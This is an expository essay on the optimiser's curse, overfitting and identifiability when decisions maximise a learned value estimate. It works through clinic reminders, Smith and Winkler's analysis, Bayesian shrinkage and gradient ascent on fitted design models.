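# Overfitting and identifiability when a learned value estimate is maximised

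## What it means to maximise a learned value estimate

A value estimate is a number computed from data to predict how good an action would be. Hospitals use value estimates to choose treatments, shops to set prices, and engineers to pick a design before building it. People usually maximise the estimate, which means taking the action with the highest number. This often leads to better decisions than guesswork, but the chosen action usually turns out worse than its estimate, because picking the highest number favours actions that the model overestimates by mistake as well as actions that are good. Decision analysts call the average shortfall the *optimiser's curse*; some authors call it the winner's curse.

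The size of the shortfall, and whether it can be reduced, depend on the source of the error. A model may have *overfitted*, meaning that it reproduces chance features of its particular sample. Or the value may not be *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine it.

### From past records to a choice

Suppose a clinic texts its patients appointment reminders and wants to find the wording that gets the most replies. The clinic does this in three steps.

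1. It collects actions with their outcomes. For each past message $i$ it records the wording $a_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the patient replied and 0 if not, perhaps with some facts $x_i$ about the patient.
2. It fits a value estimate $\hat V(a)$ to these records. The hat marks an estimate, as against the true reply rate $V(a)$. The fitted function gives a number for any wording, including wordings that the clinic never sent.
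3. It chooses the wording with the highest estimate, $\hat a = \arg\max_a \hat V(a)$.

With a dozen wordings, the last step is to pick the one with the highest estimate from a list. If the actions are described by numbers that can change in small steps, a computer can instead use gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the model's output fastest. The clinic might also want a *policy*, a rule that picks a wording for each kind of patient. The procedure is the same, but with policies in place of wordings. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, describe the standard methods as evaluating every policy under consideration and then optimising over the estimates, and call such learners "greedy".

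Now write the estimate as the true value plus an error:

$$\hat V(a) = V(a) + R(a).$$

Suppose a formal wording has a true reply rate of 33% and an error of −1 percentage point, so its estimate is 32%. A chatty wording has a true rate of 30% and an error of +6 points, so its estimate is 36%. The clinic picks the chatty wording because its estimate is higher. The resulting reply rate is three points lower than the formal wording would have achieved and six points lower than the clinic expects.

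This is not a quirk of the numbers. Let $a^*$ be the truly best wording. Since $\hat a$ has the highest estimate, $V(\hat a) + R(\hat a)$ is at least $V(a^*) + R(a^*)$, and rearranging gives

$$R(\hat a) - R(a^*) \;\ge\; V(a^*) - V(\hat a) \;\ge\; 0.$$

So the error of the chosen wording exceeds the error of the best one by at least the value the clinic gave up (in the example, seven points against three). The inequality holds for any errors, so it needs no assumption about chance.

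An error that is the same for every action doesn't change which action is chosen, but it does make the predicted value wrong. Errors that differ between actions can change the choice. If they vary much more than the true values do, the ranking mostly reflects the errors, and adding more candidates gives the search more chances to find an action whose value is greatly overestimated.

### Noise, and values that the data cannot determine

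Some of the error is sampling noise. If a wording has a true reply rate of 30% and 100 patients receive it, the observed rate will typically be off by about 4.6 percentage points. With 10,000 patients, it will typically be off by about half a point. Collecting four times as much data of the same kind halves this error.

Other errors do not shrink with more data. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) traces the distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed imagining that you knew the entire probability distribution from which the observations come. Whatever you still could not work out is a problem of identification, and the rest is a problem of statistics. Manski writes that more data cannot resolve an identification problem and that only better data can mitigate it. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020)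 formally defines a quantity as identifiable if it has the same value in any two states of the world that would produce the same distribution of data.

The clinic can run into this very easily. Say that every past message which used the patient's first name also ended with a word of thanks, and that no other message had either. Messages with neither got replies from 20% of patients, messages with both from 30%. Assume that the two effects simply add up:

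$$V = 20 + \beta_{\text{name}} \cdot \text{name} + \beta_{\text{thanks}} \cdot \text{thanks}.$$

The records then determine only the sum of the two coefficients, which is 10 points. The name may account for all 10 points, or the thanks may. A model with +25 for the name and −15 for the thanks fits the records equally well. A million more messages of the same kind would not distinguish between these possibilities, but a modest number with the name and no thanks would begin to do so.

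The ambiguity is harmless while the clinic sends only messages with both features or with neither, but it can lead to a bad choice when the clinic maximises the predicted reply rate over all four combinations. The model with +25 and −15 predicts a 45% reply rate for a message with the name alone, so the clinic would choose that message. If the thanks actually caused the whole increase in replies, the reply rate will be 20%.

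In regression this situation is called perfect multicollinearity. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) points out that it is a property of the population that generates the data, not of the sample, although people often attribute it to an unlucky sample.

A missing combination of features is one example of a more general problem, a lack of *overlap*. Overlap (also called positivity) means that every action under consideration had some chance of being taken in the data, for every kind of case. If the clinic sent its informal wording only to patients under 40, the records contain no evidence of how older patients would respond to it, and any figure a model gives for them is an extrapolation. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, call violations of overlap "essentially an identifiability problem", and they split the value of a policy into a part from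 the cases with overlap and a part from the rest.

The split lets us calculate how much is unknown. If half of the patients are under 40, and 40% of those reply to the informal wording, then sending it to everybody would bring a reply rate between 20% (no older patient replies) and 70% (all of them do). More records of the same kind would make the estimates of those two limits more precise but would not bring the limits closer together. Khan and colleagues obtain narrower intervals by assuming that the expected outcome changes only gradually between similar kinds of case. That assumption is often reasonable, but the narrower intervals depend on it, and we cannot confirm it where the records contain no cases.

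Maximising a value estimate requires more overlap than evaluating a single policy. To evaluate one policy, the data only need to cover the actions that policy takes. Picking the highest of many estimates requires decent estimates for all of them, because a badly covered action may get the highest estimate by mistake. Jin and colleagues point out that guarantees for greedy learners depend on the worst-covered action. Good coverage also becomes less plausible as the set of actions gets richer. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) identifies continuous actions and cases described by many variables as settings where existing methods may not deal with gaps in overlap. Free text is surely an extreme case, since almost all possible wordings of a reminder have never been sent.

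### Errors that the fitting itself leaves behind

Even when the data determine the true values, the fitted model may not reproduce them. A model is *misspecified* if it cannot express the true relation. For example, if replies increase with message length up to a point and then decrease, a straight line cannot match that pattern, and even unlimited data will only give the best-fitting straight line.

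One solution is a more flexible model, but flexible models also fit noise, so analysts constrain them with *regularisation*, a penalty or other device that keeps a fitted model simple but introduces some systematic error. Ridge regression, for instance, penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. Random forests and boosted decision trees, two popular flexible methods, get a similar effect from the way they combine many trees.

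*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) constructs an example in which this restraint causes the harm, and the example can be adapted to the clinic. Let $x$ measure how punctual a patient is, with zero as the average, and let $t$ be 1 for a message sent in the morning and 0 for one sent in the evening. Nearly all past messages were sent in the morning. The true outcome, some graded measure of response, is $bx$, with $b$ positive, so the time of day makes no difference. The model has one coefficient for $x$ and another for the product $tx$, which would capture a benefit of mornings for punctual patients. Because $x$ and $tx$ are equal for morning messages, the records determine the sum of the two coefficients very well but hardly constrain how that sum is split between them.

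Ordinary least squares would split $b$ between the two coefficients very differently from one sample to the next. Ridge regression gives each about $b/2$, because an equal split minimises the sum of their squares. The prediction is then $bx$ for morning messages, which is correct, but $bx/2$ for evening messages, which is too high for unpunctual patients (negative $x$) and too low for punctual ones. A maximiser will therefore move all the unpunctual patients to the evening and forecast a gain that does not exist.

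The coefficients are technically identifiable here because there are a few evening messages. With enough data, the penalty would have a negligible effect and the error would disappear. In samples of realistic size, however, the result can look much like a true failure of identification.

### Why a low prediction error does not settle the matter

Analysts normally test a fitted model on records held out from fitting. This is a good test of prediction because it catches a model that has merely memorised its sample, and a model that fails it should not be trusted. But the held-out error is an average over the actions in the data, whereas maximisation selects a single action, which may well be one that the data hardly cover.

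A second construction by Bastani and colleagues shows that an estimate can have a small typical error but a large error at its maximum. Message length runs from 0 to 1, and past lengths are spread evenly over that range. The true value rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak of 1 at length 0.99, then drops to 0 at length 1, as it might if the network discarded messages that reach the limit. A straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited data, has a slope of 0.995 and a root mean squared error of about 0.06. The line is highest at length 1, where the estimate is 0.995 and the true value is 0.

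The example's inventors acknowledge that such a sudden drop is unusual. They needed it because their example has only one dimension. With many features, there are many more regions where a model can be badly wrong without raising its average error much.

The test fails for a simpler reason when the data do not determine a value. The clinic's held-out messages, like the rest, never contain the name without the thanks, so the model with +25 and −15 scores the same as the correct one. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models with equally good held-out performance. Which one it returns can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed. They describe the usual test as a guarantee about aggregate performance on future data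 from the same distribution, but a maximiser that changes which actions occur also changes the distribution.

### Three checks that share a name

One needs to test the chosen action. Several different procedures are called held-out evaluation, and they are not equally strong.

The strongest check is to observe new true outcomes for the chosen action. The clinic can send the winning wording to some randomly chosen patients and count the replies. It can sometimes do without a new trial if it assigned the wording of past messages at random and held out some of those records. *Inverse propensity weighting* uses the cases where the action taken matches the proposed one, and weights each by one over the probability of that action. Suppose each of five wordings had a one-in-five chance, and 200 of 1,000 held-out patients received the winner, of whom 60 replied. Each reply counts five times, which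 gives an estimate of 300 replies per 1,000 patients, or 30%.

The check uses recorded outcomes rather than a model's predictions, so it can detect an overestimate from any of the sources above. It requires known probabilities, and overlap for the actions that the policy takes. It also becomes very noisy when there are many actions. With 500 equally likely wordings, about two of the 1,000 patients would have received the winning one. The outcomes must also not have been used to choose the policy. Portugaly (2018), in *Unbiased Estimation of the Value of an Optimized Policy*, notes that even data from a randomised test generally give a biased value for a policy built from those same data. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin point out that the optimiser may still use information about who the test patients are, but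 not which actions they received or what happened to them.

A weaker check fits a second model to separate data and lets it score the chosen action. The second model predicts outcomes and does not observe them. For a given choice $\hat a$, its estimate is on average

$$V(\hat a) + \mathbb{E}[R_2(\hat a)],$$

where $R_2$ is its own error. If that error is pure noise, it averages to zero, because the search never had access to the second sample. The check can therefore reveal that the first model's estimate was high by luck. It cannot be relied on to reveal an error that both models share, and models of the same family, with the same penalty and the same gaps in their data, will tend to share a good deal. In the example with morning and evening messages, a second ridge regression on new records splits the coefficient in the same way and confirms the imaginary gain. A model of a different kind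 might disagree, which would be a useful warning. Agreement would prove much less, since both models may be extrapolating into the same gap.

A judge is the person or language model that grades the candidates, and it may grade the same text differently on different occasions. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) examines this for best-of-N selection, which means producing N candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. The winner tends to be a candidate whose grades were high partly by chance. A new grade from the same judge, independent of those used to select the winner, is not inflated by this selection, and on average it equals the judge's mean grade for the winner.

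That mean can still differ from real quality. If the judge consistently favours exclamation marks, the fresh grade will have the same bias as the old ones. The independence of the grades is also an assumption. If the judge is itself a fitted model, noise from the data it was fitted to is now a fixed part of it and affects every grade it gives. Calling the same judge again could not expose that error, though refitting the judge to separate data could expose some of it.

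## Smith and Winkler on choosing the highest of several estimates

In the simplest case, there are only a few options and the only error in the estimates is random noise. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and studied it for decision analysts, who advise on choices such as which project a company should fund. They imagine a $50,000 study that estimates the value of each project, where a perfect analysis might cost millions. A project's "true value" is what the perfect analysis would find. The company funds the project with the highest estimate.

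The idea is older than the name "optimizer's curse". *The Optimizer's Curse* cites Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who wrote in 1971 about oil companies bidding for drilling rights. The winning bidder tends to be a company that overestimated the oil, which is why the effect is called the "winner's curse". In 1974 Brown discussed a similar bias in revenue forecasts for capital investments. Harrison and March (1984) called the difference between the outcome and the estimate *postdecision surprise*. *What causes post-decision disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) cites Harrison and March, along with Smith and Winkler, for the Bayesian remedy described below.

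### The proof

Suppose that every estimate is unbiased, so that for any one option the errors would average to zero if analysts repeated the study many times. As before, $a^*$ is the truly best option and $\hat a$ the one with the highest estimate, so $\hat V(\hat a)$ is at least $\hat V(a^*)$ in every repetition. Averaging over the noise, with the true values fixed, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V(\hat a)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\hat V(a^*)] \;=\; V(a^*) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[V(\hat a)].$$

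The equality holds because $a^*$ is the same option in every repetition, so its estimate is unbiased. The last step holds because no option has a higher true value than $a^*$. The highest estimate is therefore, on average, at least as high as the true value of the chosen option. The average difference is the expected disappointment, which is zero only if the company is certain to choose $a^*$.

Unbiasedness does not carry over to $\hat a$ because the errors help to determine which option $\hat a$ is.

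The chain also splits the disappointment into two parts. One is the amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the best true value. The other is the value the company loses by sometimes choosing a worse option.

### How large the disappointment is

Smith and Winkler start with three options whose true value is zero, and estimates whose errors are independent and have a standard normal distribution. All three estimates fall below zero only one time in eight, so the highest estimate is too high seven times in eight. The highest estimate averages $3/(2\sqrt{\pi})$, or about 0.85. If the errors have a standard deviation of $10 million, a company that picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed by $8.5 million. The disappointment comes from the forecast and not the choice, since all three options are equally good.

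The disappointment grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. In standard deviations of the errors, it is 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give 1.74 for fifteen. For a thousand options, it would be only about 3.2.

The disappointment does not average out over many separate decisions. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer’s curse*, describes a decision tree in which chance first determines which of many situations you are in, and you then choose between two options. If the two options are always equally good and the errors in their estimated values are independent and standard normal, the estimated value of each situation is too high by 0.56 on average, and so is the estimated value of the whole tree, however many situations it contains.

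Choosing the highest estimate leads to less disappointment on average when the estimates share the same errors. Estimates for several ways of developing one oil field, for instance, may all depend on the same guess about how much oil is there. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the average disappointment is half the fixed amount. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half of the time, and the average disappointment is zero.

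Disappointment is greatest when the true values are equal. To illustrate the unequal case, Smith and Winkler set the three true values to $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$ and kept the same errors. The disappointment figures they printed for this case were wrong, and they published a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) after a reader, Tim Nieman, told them.

| Distance $\Delta$ | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
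|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The disappointment still falls as the options move apart, but much more slowly than the paper originally claimed. The wrong figures still appear in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), which reproduces the original page without the correction.

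The correction attributes the mistake to the simulation model and gives no details, but the printed figures match the first part of the disappointment in the proof, the average gap between the highest estimate and the *best* true value. If that is what the simulation computed, it left out the value lost through wrong choices. At a distance of 1, this loss is 0.54 − 0.22 = 0.32, more than half of the total. The loss is largest at intermediate distances, because a wrong choice loses no value when the options are equal and rarely happens when they are far apart.

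Unequal noise makes the problem much worse. In February 2026 the pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a charity evaluator that ranks thirty programmes by lives saved per million dollars. The true effects have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. When every estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 50, the top programme in the median run saves about 50 fewer lives per million dollars than estimated, though picking the highest estimate is still the best policy.

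In another simulation, titotal made the errors four times as large for half of the programmes, without changing the distribution of their true effects. One of these "speculative" programmes then had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. An evaluator who ignored the speculative programmes and took the best-looking of the others saved nearly twice as many lives. This result shows that the curse can lead to bad decisions when some estimates are less reliable than others. Gelman's description of the curse as a problem of over-optimistic forecasts, not bad decisions, is fair when all estimates are equally reliable.

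### Pulling the estimates towards a prior mean

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence of an option's true value. Before seeing the estimates, the analyst writes down a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true values. She also describes how accurate the estimates are. Bayes' rule uses this accuracy to combine the prior with the estimates into a *posterior* distribution for each true value, and she ranks the options by their posterior means.

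If everything is normal and independent, the posterior mean is a weighted average:

$$m(a) = \alpha\,\hat V(a) + (1-\alpha)\,\mu, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + (\sigma/\tau)^2}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the prior mean, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true values around it, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. Statisticians call this pull towards the prior mean *shrinkage*. The weight on the estimate is 1 if the estimate is exact and one half if $\sigma = \tau$. It depends only on the ratio of $\sigma$ to $\tau$, so an uncertain estimate can still deserve a high weight if the true values of options of that kind vary widely.

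Suppose a company's projects are worth $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $10 million. Analysts value a plant extension at $25 million, with a standard deviation of $5 million for the error. They value a new product at $40 million, but here the standard deviation of the error is $20 million. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the posterior means are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{plant extension:}\quad & 0.8 \times 25 + 0.2 \times 10 = 22,\\
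\text{new product:}\quad & 0.2 \times 40 + 0.8 \times 10 = 16.
\end{aligned}$$

The company should extend the plant, even though the new product has the higher estimate. The two options would have been equally good if the product's estimate had been $70 million.

The charity simulation uses the same two weights. The highest estimate among fifteen well-measured programmes averages about 194 lives, of which 80%, or 155, are real. The highest among fifteen speculative programmes averages about 388, of which only 20%, or 78, are real. After applying the weights, titotal's evaluator chose a well-measured programme 90% of the time and made the right choice between the two kinds about 75% of the time.

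If all options have the same prior mean and the same weight, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged and only lowers the forecast. Before shrinking the estimates, analysts should also subtract any systematic error whose size they know. A systematic error of unknown size, which more data would not remove, is a harder problem.

### Why the posterior mean does not disappoint

It may seem odd that the adjustment works, since the company still chooses the highest of several numbers. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, objected that the adjustment merely produces new estimates with the same problem. The comment appears under Muehlhauser (2011), *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

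The answer depends on what one holds fixed. An ordinary estimate is unbiased when we hold the true value fixed and average over the noise. The company is in the opposite position, because it has seen the estimates and does not know the true values. The posterior mean is by definition the average true value given the estimates:

$$m(a) = \mathbb{E}[\,V(a) \mid \text{all the estimates}\,].$$

The estimates determine which option, $\tilde a$, has the highest posterior mean. Choosing it adds no information about the true values, so its average true value given the estimates is still $m(\tilde a)$. This is true for every possible set of estimates, so it is also true on average over all of them. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö prove the result without assuming a particular shape for the distributions.

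Choosing $\tilde a$ is also at least as good on average as any other choice based on the estimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short argument. Given the estimates, the average true value of any choice is its posterior mean, and no choice has a higher posterior mean than $\tilde a$.

Posterior means are biased in the other sense. A project with a true value of $30 million and an estimate as reliable as the one for the plant extension would have an average posterior mean of only $26 million. An executive who looks back at the company's few best projects will find that the analysts underrated them, but the average error across all the projects the company chose will be zero.

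The formula does not contain the number of options, which is also puzzling. Senn (2008) discusses a paradox due to the statistician Philip Dawid. Frequentist statisticians generally accept that selection matters for later inference, but a Bayesian posterior already takes all the data into account, so selecting an option because of its data does not change the posterior. The two views are compatible here because the highest estimate tends to lie further above the prior mean when there are more options, and shrinkage removes a fixed share of that larger distance.

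### What happens when the prior is wrong

All of this assumes that the prior matches the real distribution of true values. Ben-Haim objects by asking where one is supposed to get these distributions. A commenter under Muehlhauser's post similarly complained that it isn't obvious which prior to use.

In the charity example, the highest of thirty equally reliable estimates averages about 228 lives. The correct weight is 0.8, so the programme saves about 183, and an uncorrected forecast is 46 too high. The correct weight depends on the spread of the true effects, so an evaluator who guesses that spread wrongly will also get the correction wrong.

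- If she guesses 200 instead of 100, the weight is 0.94 and the forecast is still 32 too high.
- If she guesses 50, the weight is 0.5 and the forecast is 68 too low.

An overconfident prior can therefore give a worse forecast than no correction, though in this example it does not change which programme she picks.

When estimates differ in reliability, the prior can determine which option is chosen. If the average project in the earlier example were worth $30 million instead of $10 million, the plant extension would have a posterior mean of $26 million and the new product one of $32 million, so the company would choose the new product. The order changes at a prior mean of $20 million. The new product's posterior mean places 80% of the weight on the prior, but the company has few precedents on which to base a prior for a truly novel product.

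Ben-Haim proposes a method that doesn't use probabilities. The company sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option that could still reach it despite the largest error in its estimate, measured relative to an error scale for that option. If the minimum is $15 million and the scales are the standard deviations above, the plant extension can fall short of its estimate by two standard deviations before it misses the minimum, and the new product by only 1.25, so the company extends the plant. If the minimum is $30 million, only the new product's estimate exceeds it, so the company chooses the new product. The method doesn't need a prior for the true values, but somebody must still choose the minimum and judge how large each error might be.

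Another reply is that taking the estimates at face value is no more neutral than stating a prior. It gives every estimate a weight of 1, which is the formula's limit as $\tau$ goes to infinity. An analyst who declines to state a prior is therefore acting as if projects could have practically any value. I find it hard to see why anyone should prefer that assumption to a rough but considered guess, although the charity example shows that it is better to guess too wide a prior than too narrow a one.

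A prior with the wrong shape can do only limited harm on average if its mean and variance are right. *Mean-variance constrained priors have finite maximum Bayes risk* (Chen, 2023) shows that, when the noise is normal, the average squared error of the resulting posterior mean stays below a fixed bound, whatever the true and assumed shapes and the amount of noise. But this bound applies to the average error over all options, while maximisation depends on the most extreme ones. The result also assumes that the mean and variance are correct, and these are the main things in dispute.

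titotal notes that correlated errors weaken the optimizer's curse, so a correction that ignores them goes too far, while rare, very large errors strengthen it. An evaluator who has investigated the leading options more closely may already have removed part of the overestimate. The charity evaluator GiveWell does not apply an explicit correction, partly because of such difficulties, and believes that its close scrutiny already reduces the problem. It does discount some weakly supported results, for example by multiplying the measured income gains from deworming by 0.13. titotal is not fully convinced, because GiveWell seems to judge each programme separately and may still favour the more uncertain ones when it compares them.

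### Estimating the prior from the options themselves

A *hierarchical model* partly addresses the objection by treating the options as members of one population and estimating that population's mean and spread from their results. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, Smith and Winkler suggest a version that pulls each estimate towards a mixture of a general prior mean and the average of the current estimates. Gelman reports that he, Rogard and Lu independently used hierarchical Bayesian inference for decision trees in a 2007 paper, and also used a method that simulates new data from a fitted model.

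A commenter in the LessWrong discussion gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with a number. The first label gives the exact number of coins, 50. Each of the other nine gives the true number plus random noise, equal to the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. Those labels show 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The obvious choice is the box marked 60.

The nine noisy labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The dice alone produce a variance of 66.5. This leaves only about 5 for real differences between the boxes, so the weight is 5/71.5, or 0.07. The label of 60 shrinks to

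$$48.6 + 0.07 \times (60 - 48.6) \approx 49.4,$$

which is less than 50, so the exact box is the better choice. In fact each of the nine boxes contained 45 coins. The corrected figure is still too high because the noise happened to be positive on average, but it leads to the right decision.

The margin is small, however, and a variance calculated from nine numbers is typically off by about half its size. If the estimate from the labels had put the variance of the real differences at 40, the same box would have come out highest, at 52.9. With the three or four options of a typical decision analysis, the estimated variance would be even less accurate, and the analyst would have to rely mostly on their own prior.

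More elaborate models let the amount of shrinkage differ between options. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) does this for collections of experiments. Its prior has one scale shared by all experiments and an additional factor for each, so the model can shrink an exceptional result less than a fixed weight would. This helps avoid underestimating real successes, but it may leave some lucky results overestimated.

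The box example also depended on knowing the dice. If the true values and the errors are both normal, one estimate per option can be used to estimate only the total variance $\tau^2 + \sigma^2$. How much of that variance comes from real differences and how much from noise is not identifiable, so neither is the weight. Randomised trials solve this problem for sampling noise because they provide standard errors, but a consultant's valuation of a project usually comes with nothing comparable.

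Records of past decisions can supply some of the missing information, although they contain true outcomes only for the chosen options. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö developed a method for such records that alternates between filling in the expected values of the rejected options and refitting the model. They tested it on simulated decisions in which systematic optimism caused 44% of the total disappointment and selection caused the rest. The method attributed 49% of the disappointment to optimism, while an ordinary regression on the chosen options alone attributed all of it to optimism.

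They then applied the method to 5,610 decisions about transport infrastructure between 2000 and 2014, with up to 33 alternatives each. The chosen projects cost $2.77 billion more than estimated. Only about 24% of the overrun came from systematic bias, which suggests that most of it would have occurred even with honest, level-headed estimators. The exact split depends on the shape the model assumes for the distributions, since nobody can observe what the rejected alternatives would have cost.

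These methods don't help much with an option unlike any in the records. Pooling it with ordinary options assumes that it belongs to the same population, which may be the point in dispute. Better evidence about the option itself helps more. If a further study reduced the error for the new product from $20 million to $5 million, two executives whose prior means differ by $20 million would disagree about its value by $4 million instead of $16 million.

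## Gradient ascent on a fitted model of a design

Engineers and chemists often have measurements of existing designs, such as proteins, drug molecules or machine parts, and want a design that is better than any of them. Testing a new design can be slow, expensive or dangerous, so they fit a neural network to the measurements and search for a design with a high predicted value. This is *offline model-based optimisation* if they cannot take new measurements during the search.

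Smith and Winkler's company chose from a short list, but a protein of 237 amino acids has more than $10^{300}$ possible sequences. Designers can't score them all, so they often use gradient ascent.

### How the search works

Let $x$ be the list of numbers that describes a design, and $\hat V(x)$ the network's prediction of its value.

1. The designer picks a starting design $x_0$, usually one from the records.
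2. The computer calculates the gradient $\nabla\hat V(x_0)$, a list that gives, for each number in the design, how fast the prediction rises as that number increases. For a neural network, this takes little more time than a few predictions, however long the list is.
3. The computer changes every number in proportion to its entry in the gradient, and then repeats the calculation from the new design:

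$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta\,\nabla \hat V(x_k).$$

The step size $\eta$ is a small positive number. Suppose the predicted value of a bracket rises by 3 for each extra millimetre of thickness and falls by 4 for each extra millimetre of width. With $\eta = 0.1$, one step makes the bracket 0.3 mm thicker and 0.4 mm narrower, and raises the predicted value by about $0.3\times 3 + 0.4\times 4 = 2.5$.

A protein is a string of letters, so it cannot change in the small steps that gradient ascent takes. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) therefore represents the letters as continuous log-probabilities. Other methods use a network that turns each design into a short list of numbers and back, and a search over text can use a language model's embeddings of the text.

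### Why ascent finds error so quickly

Suppose that 300 numbers describe a machine part and that its true value is linear, $V(x) = w\cdot x$. The weight vector $w$ has length 1, so the best possible step of length 1 raises the value by 1. An engineer estimates the weights from data, and each estimate has an independent error with mean zero and variance 0.01. Write the estimated vector as $\hat w = w + e$. Its squared length is on average

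$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat w|^2 = |w|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,|e|^2 = 1 + 300\times 0.01 = 4,$$

so its length is about 2. The gradient of a linear model is its weight vector, which means that a step of length 1 up the gradient goes along $\hat w/|\hat w|$. The two gains are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{predicted:}\quad & \hat w\cdot\frac{\hat w}{|\hat w|} = |\hat w| \approx 2,\\
\text{true:}\quad & w\cdot\frac{\hat w}{|\hat w|} = \frac{1 + w\cdot e}{|\hat w|} \approx \frac{1}{2}.
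\end{aligned}$$

The step is still worth taking, since a random step would gain nothing on average. But the engineer gets a quarter of the predicted gain, and half the gain the best step would have given.

If the engineer had fixed a direction before seeing the data, the prediction for a unit step would typically be off by 0.1. In the gradient direction it is off by 1.5, because every error in the weights shifts the step in the direction that raises the prediction. An error $e_i$ in one weight moves the corresponding feature by an extra $e_i/|\hat w|$ and adds $e_i$ to the prediction per unit of that movement. The product, $e_i^2/|\hat w|$, is never negative and averages 0.005, so the 300 contributions add up to 1.5 without cancelling.

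Choosing from a list leads to large errors much more slowly than gradient ascent does. If a thousand equally good options had independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate would be too high by about 0.32 on average. An error of 1.5 would require roughly $10^{50}$ such options.

The problem grows with the number of features if the precision of each weight stays the same:

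| Number of weights | Predicted gain of a unit step | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 1.14 | 0.88 |
| 300 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 5.57 | 0.18 |

More data would help. With four times as many records, the error variance would fall to 0.0025, and the 300-weight model would predict a gain of 1.32, while the actual gain would be 0.76. Shrinkage would correct the forecast but not the direction of the step. With the original number of records, the average square of the true weights is 1/300, a third of the error variance, so the formula from the previous section multiplies every estimate by one quarter and lowers the forecast to 0.5.

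A second model can also correct the forecast. Let the engineer fit one to new records, with independent errors $e'$. It scores the chosen step at

$$(w + e')\cdot\frac{\hat w}{|\hat w|},$$

which averages about 0.5, the true gain, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

In this example the true value keeps rising however far the ascent goes, but real designs usually have limits. Suppose that the true value also falls by 0.1 times the squared distance from the starting design, which would be hard to notice in records that all lie close to it. After a distance $t$ the model predicts a gain of $2t$, while the true gain is about $0.5t - 0.1t^2$. The true gain peaks at a distance of 2.5, returns to zero at a distance of 5, where the model predicts a gain of 10, and is negative beyond that. *Over-optimisation* means maximising an estimate so far that the true value stops rising, or falls, while the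 estimate still rises. A second linear model would remove the noise from the forecast but would still predict a gain of 2.5 at a distance of 5, because it can't represent the curve either.

### A feature that never varied

We can now add a 301st number, the thickness of a coating, which was the same for every part in the records. If we measure it as a difference from that thickness, it is zero in every record. Its weight then has no effect on how well the model fits, so the data cannot determine that weight.

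The fitting procedure still produces some number for that weight. If the procedure starts from an initial set of weights and adjusts them to reduce the error on the records, nothing ever moves this one away from its initial value. Suppose the initial value is 1.5, while in truth each extra unit of coating lowers the value by 1. The estimated vector now has a length of about $\sqrt{4 + 1.5^2} = 2.5$, and a unit step along it has these gains:

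$$\begin{aligned}
\text{predicted:}\quad & 2.5,\\
\text{true:}\quad & \frac{1 + 1.5\times(-1)}{2.5} = -0.2,\\
\text{second model, same initial weights:}\quad & \frac{1 + 1.5\times 1.5}{2.5} = 1.3.
\end{aligned}$$

The second model shows that the first forecast was too high, but the step chosen with it still makes the part worse. As with the clinic's messages, more records of the same kind would not help.

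The result depends on how the two fits are related. If the second fit started from different random weights, the two models might disagree about the coating. A ridge penalty would set the weight to zero in both fits, so the ascent would not change the coating. That mistake is fairly safe if the search can change every feature, but ridge regression can fail badly when the search can change only some of them, as in the refugee placement case below.

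Real datasets can leave many directions undetermined. In one task that Trabucco and colleagues use, each design consists of the 5,126 weights of a controller for a simulated hopping robot, and the dataset has 3,200 records. A linear model fitted to these records would leave more than 1,900 directions undetermined. A neural network's predictions along such directions depend on its architecture, initial weights and training details.

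### Adversarial examples

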